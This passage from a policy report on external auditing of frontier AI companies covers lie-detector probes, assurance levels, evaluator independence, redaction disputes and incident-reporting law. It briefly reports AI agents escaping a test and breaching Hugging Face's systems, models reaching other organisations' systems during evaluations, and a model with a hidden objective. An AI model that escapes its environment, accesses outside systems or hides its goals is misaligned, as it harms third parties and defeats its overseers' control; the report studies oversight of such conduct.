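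The lie detectors had a more serious weakness, which was that they worked poorly on kinds of lies they had not learned from. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had learned from but only 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie. Auditors mostly worry about lies that nobody asked for, so these results do not show that one hidden layer is enough.

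The experiment also did not cover weights, training data or internal documents. The paper cites an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues started with how much confidence an audit should support, then asked what the auditor would need to see. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

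| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; full safety arguments; staff from several departments | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
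| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; extensive continuous monitoring; anything else of concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | No |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

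An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers use. The forecast for this level depended on better ways to protect trade secrets and on standard methods. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. METR's access at Anthropic may go as deep as AAL-2 requires, but without standards, outsiders can't easily compare it with another evaluator's access elsewhere.

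The levels apply to the company as a whole, as METR's assessments do, because the riskiest model may be one that customers never see. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could run those weights without the safeguards.

These audits have a wider scope than the US government's tests, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. But the typical access listed for AAL-1 and AAL-2 includes neither users' conversations nor surveys of users. An auditor with that access could confirm that a company has a policy on emotional dependence and follows it, but couldn't find out how many users are dependent. An audit would also need usage logs and follow-up studies to cover addiction properly.

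### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding might apply only to one version of a chatbot, with a particular safety filter and no memory of earlier conversations. If the company switched on memory, the finding would lapse even though the model had not changed.

Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each week of making a change that invalidates an audit finding. The chance that the finding still holds is 0.9^12, or 28 per cent, after 12 weeks and under 1 per cent after a year. New York City's hiring law lets employers rely on an audit for a year, which would be far too long for a product that changes this often. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so some of its findings could be out of date before publication.

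Under the proposal, auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest. The company will usually know about a change before anyone else, so the scheme works only if the company must report changes or the monitoring can detect them.

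### Who pays

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named its first, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

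On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that embedded evaluators should not belong to an AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A firm that helps its clients adopt AI has a reason to want the models to look safe. It also has a reason to find faults before its clients do, but it could act on them without making them public.

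Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. If six companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withdraw only a sixth of the money, whereas a company that pays its evaluator directly can withdraw all of it. But under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would start the fund. The companies could still act together against an evaluator they all disliked, unless the law fixed their contributions and someone else distributed the money.

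Evaluators that refuse the companies' money can have other ties to them. Transluce, itself an evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum behind the letter. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's 12 members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who have moved between the two. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) adds that the employment checks in AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, miss recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers.

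This evidence shows close ties and weak rules, but not that any evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships affected what it published.

Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would close some gaps in AEF-1 but also exclude some of the people who know the most about the work. David Duvenaud, who signed the letter and used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, said in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that evaluators "have to be protected from retaliation". The signatories ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

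### Who chooses

Anthropic is also working with METR and with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. In October it said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic chose all of these evaluators itself. Under its criteria, evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

A company that can choose its auditor can shop around for a favourable result. Suppose its safeguards are borderline, so that each audit firm has an independent 50 per cent chance of approving them. If the company quietly approaches three firms and publishes only a favourable result, its chance of at least one approval rises to 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³), even if every firm is honest.

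Under the letter's proposal, companies would embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. A company would then benefit less from a lenient auditor, but it would still decide whom to invite. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, accreditation for auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies.

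Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the plant cannot choose or dismiss them. To copy that arrangement for AI, a public body would need legal authority and enough experts, and it would have to recruit them even though they could earn much more at the companies they inspect.

### Who approves the text

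Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Stan's summary of the report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

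Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to check and approve reports from new firms until those firms are familiar with its models. New evaluators are in the weakest position to object, and Anthropic could correct their factual errors without having a veto. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

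The companies have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator who moves from one company to another could take valuable knowledge along without copying any files. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

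Both precautions would make evaluations less informative. Employees may not speak freely about safety problems in front of a colleague, and the letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff. If the ban on working at two companies covered whole organisations, a single evaluator could not do what METR did in its pilot and compare several companies over the same month. A ban covering only individuals would still allow such comparisons if the evaluator kept its teams separate.

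The two sides disagree less about whether to allow redactions than about who decides what qualifies. The letter accepts temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Knowing the length of a training run, for example, might help a competitor, but it might also help an evaluator work out how fast models are improving.

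A company could redact the public version of a report but let someone else see the full text. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The letter calls for "prompt and unfiltered" communication with boards. A regulator would be a better check than a board, which shares the company's interest in avoiding embarrassment. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes over individual redactions by a fixed deadline.

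Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them can train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in August in which AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. Controlled redactions in the code and hardware checks on what was running protected Google's own secrets. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process. The method suits tests with fixed questions, but would not help an evaluator who needs to interview staff or follow a decision through the company's records.

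### The White House accord and California's SB 53

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) described outside assessment as something companies might use "where appropriate". Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Internal teams are to address the risks they find, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the response.

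Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from formal qualifications, but the accord does have these gaps. One company could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, another could hire a critic with full access, and both could say they had kept the promise. The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

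The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models says that companies whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This would save evaluators money, but it doesn't settle how deep their access should go.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding, unlike the accord. But it mainly requires disclosure and does not require an outside audit. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as narrow, centred on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

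The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger this duty. The agents had escaped from a test, and the damage was to computer systems. The law also gives outside investigators no right of access after an incident, so OpenAI could set the terms on which METR and Redwood Research examined the breach. The accord might have put an auditor inside OpenAI earlier, but it does not specify what that auditor could have seen.

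It is reasonable to exempt evaluations from incident reporting, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a company that had to report each instance would have a reason to test less. But the exemption makes little sense once a model has left the test environment and reached someone else's computers. A better definition would exempt only behaviour that stayed inside the test and count unauthorised access to outside systems as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic's four incidents, in which models reached other organisations' systems during evaluations, would then be reportable.

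Goyal and colleagues write that legislators are moving towards compulsory audits and similar assessments. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require audits of frontier AI companies, and a California law of September 2026 on children's use of companion chatbots.
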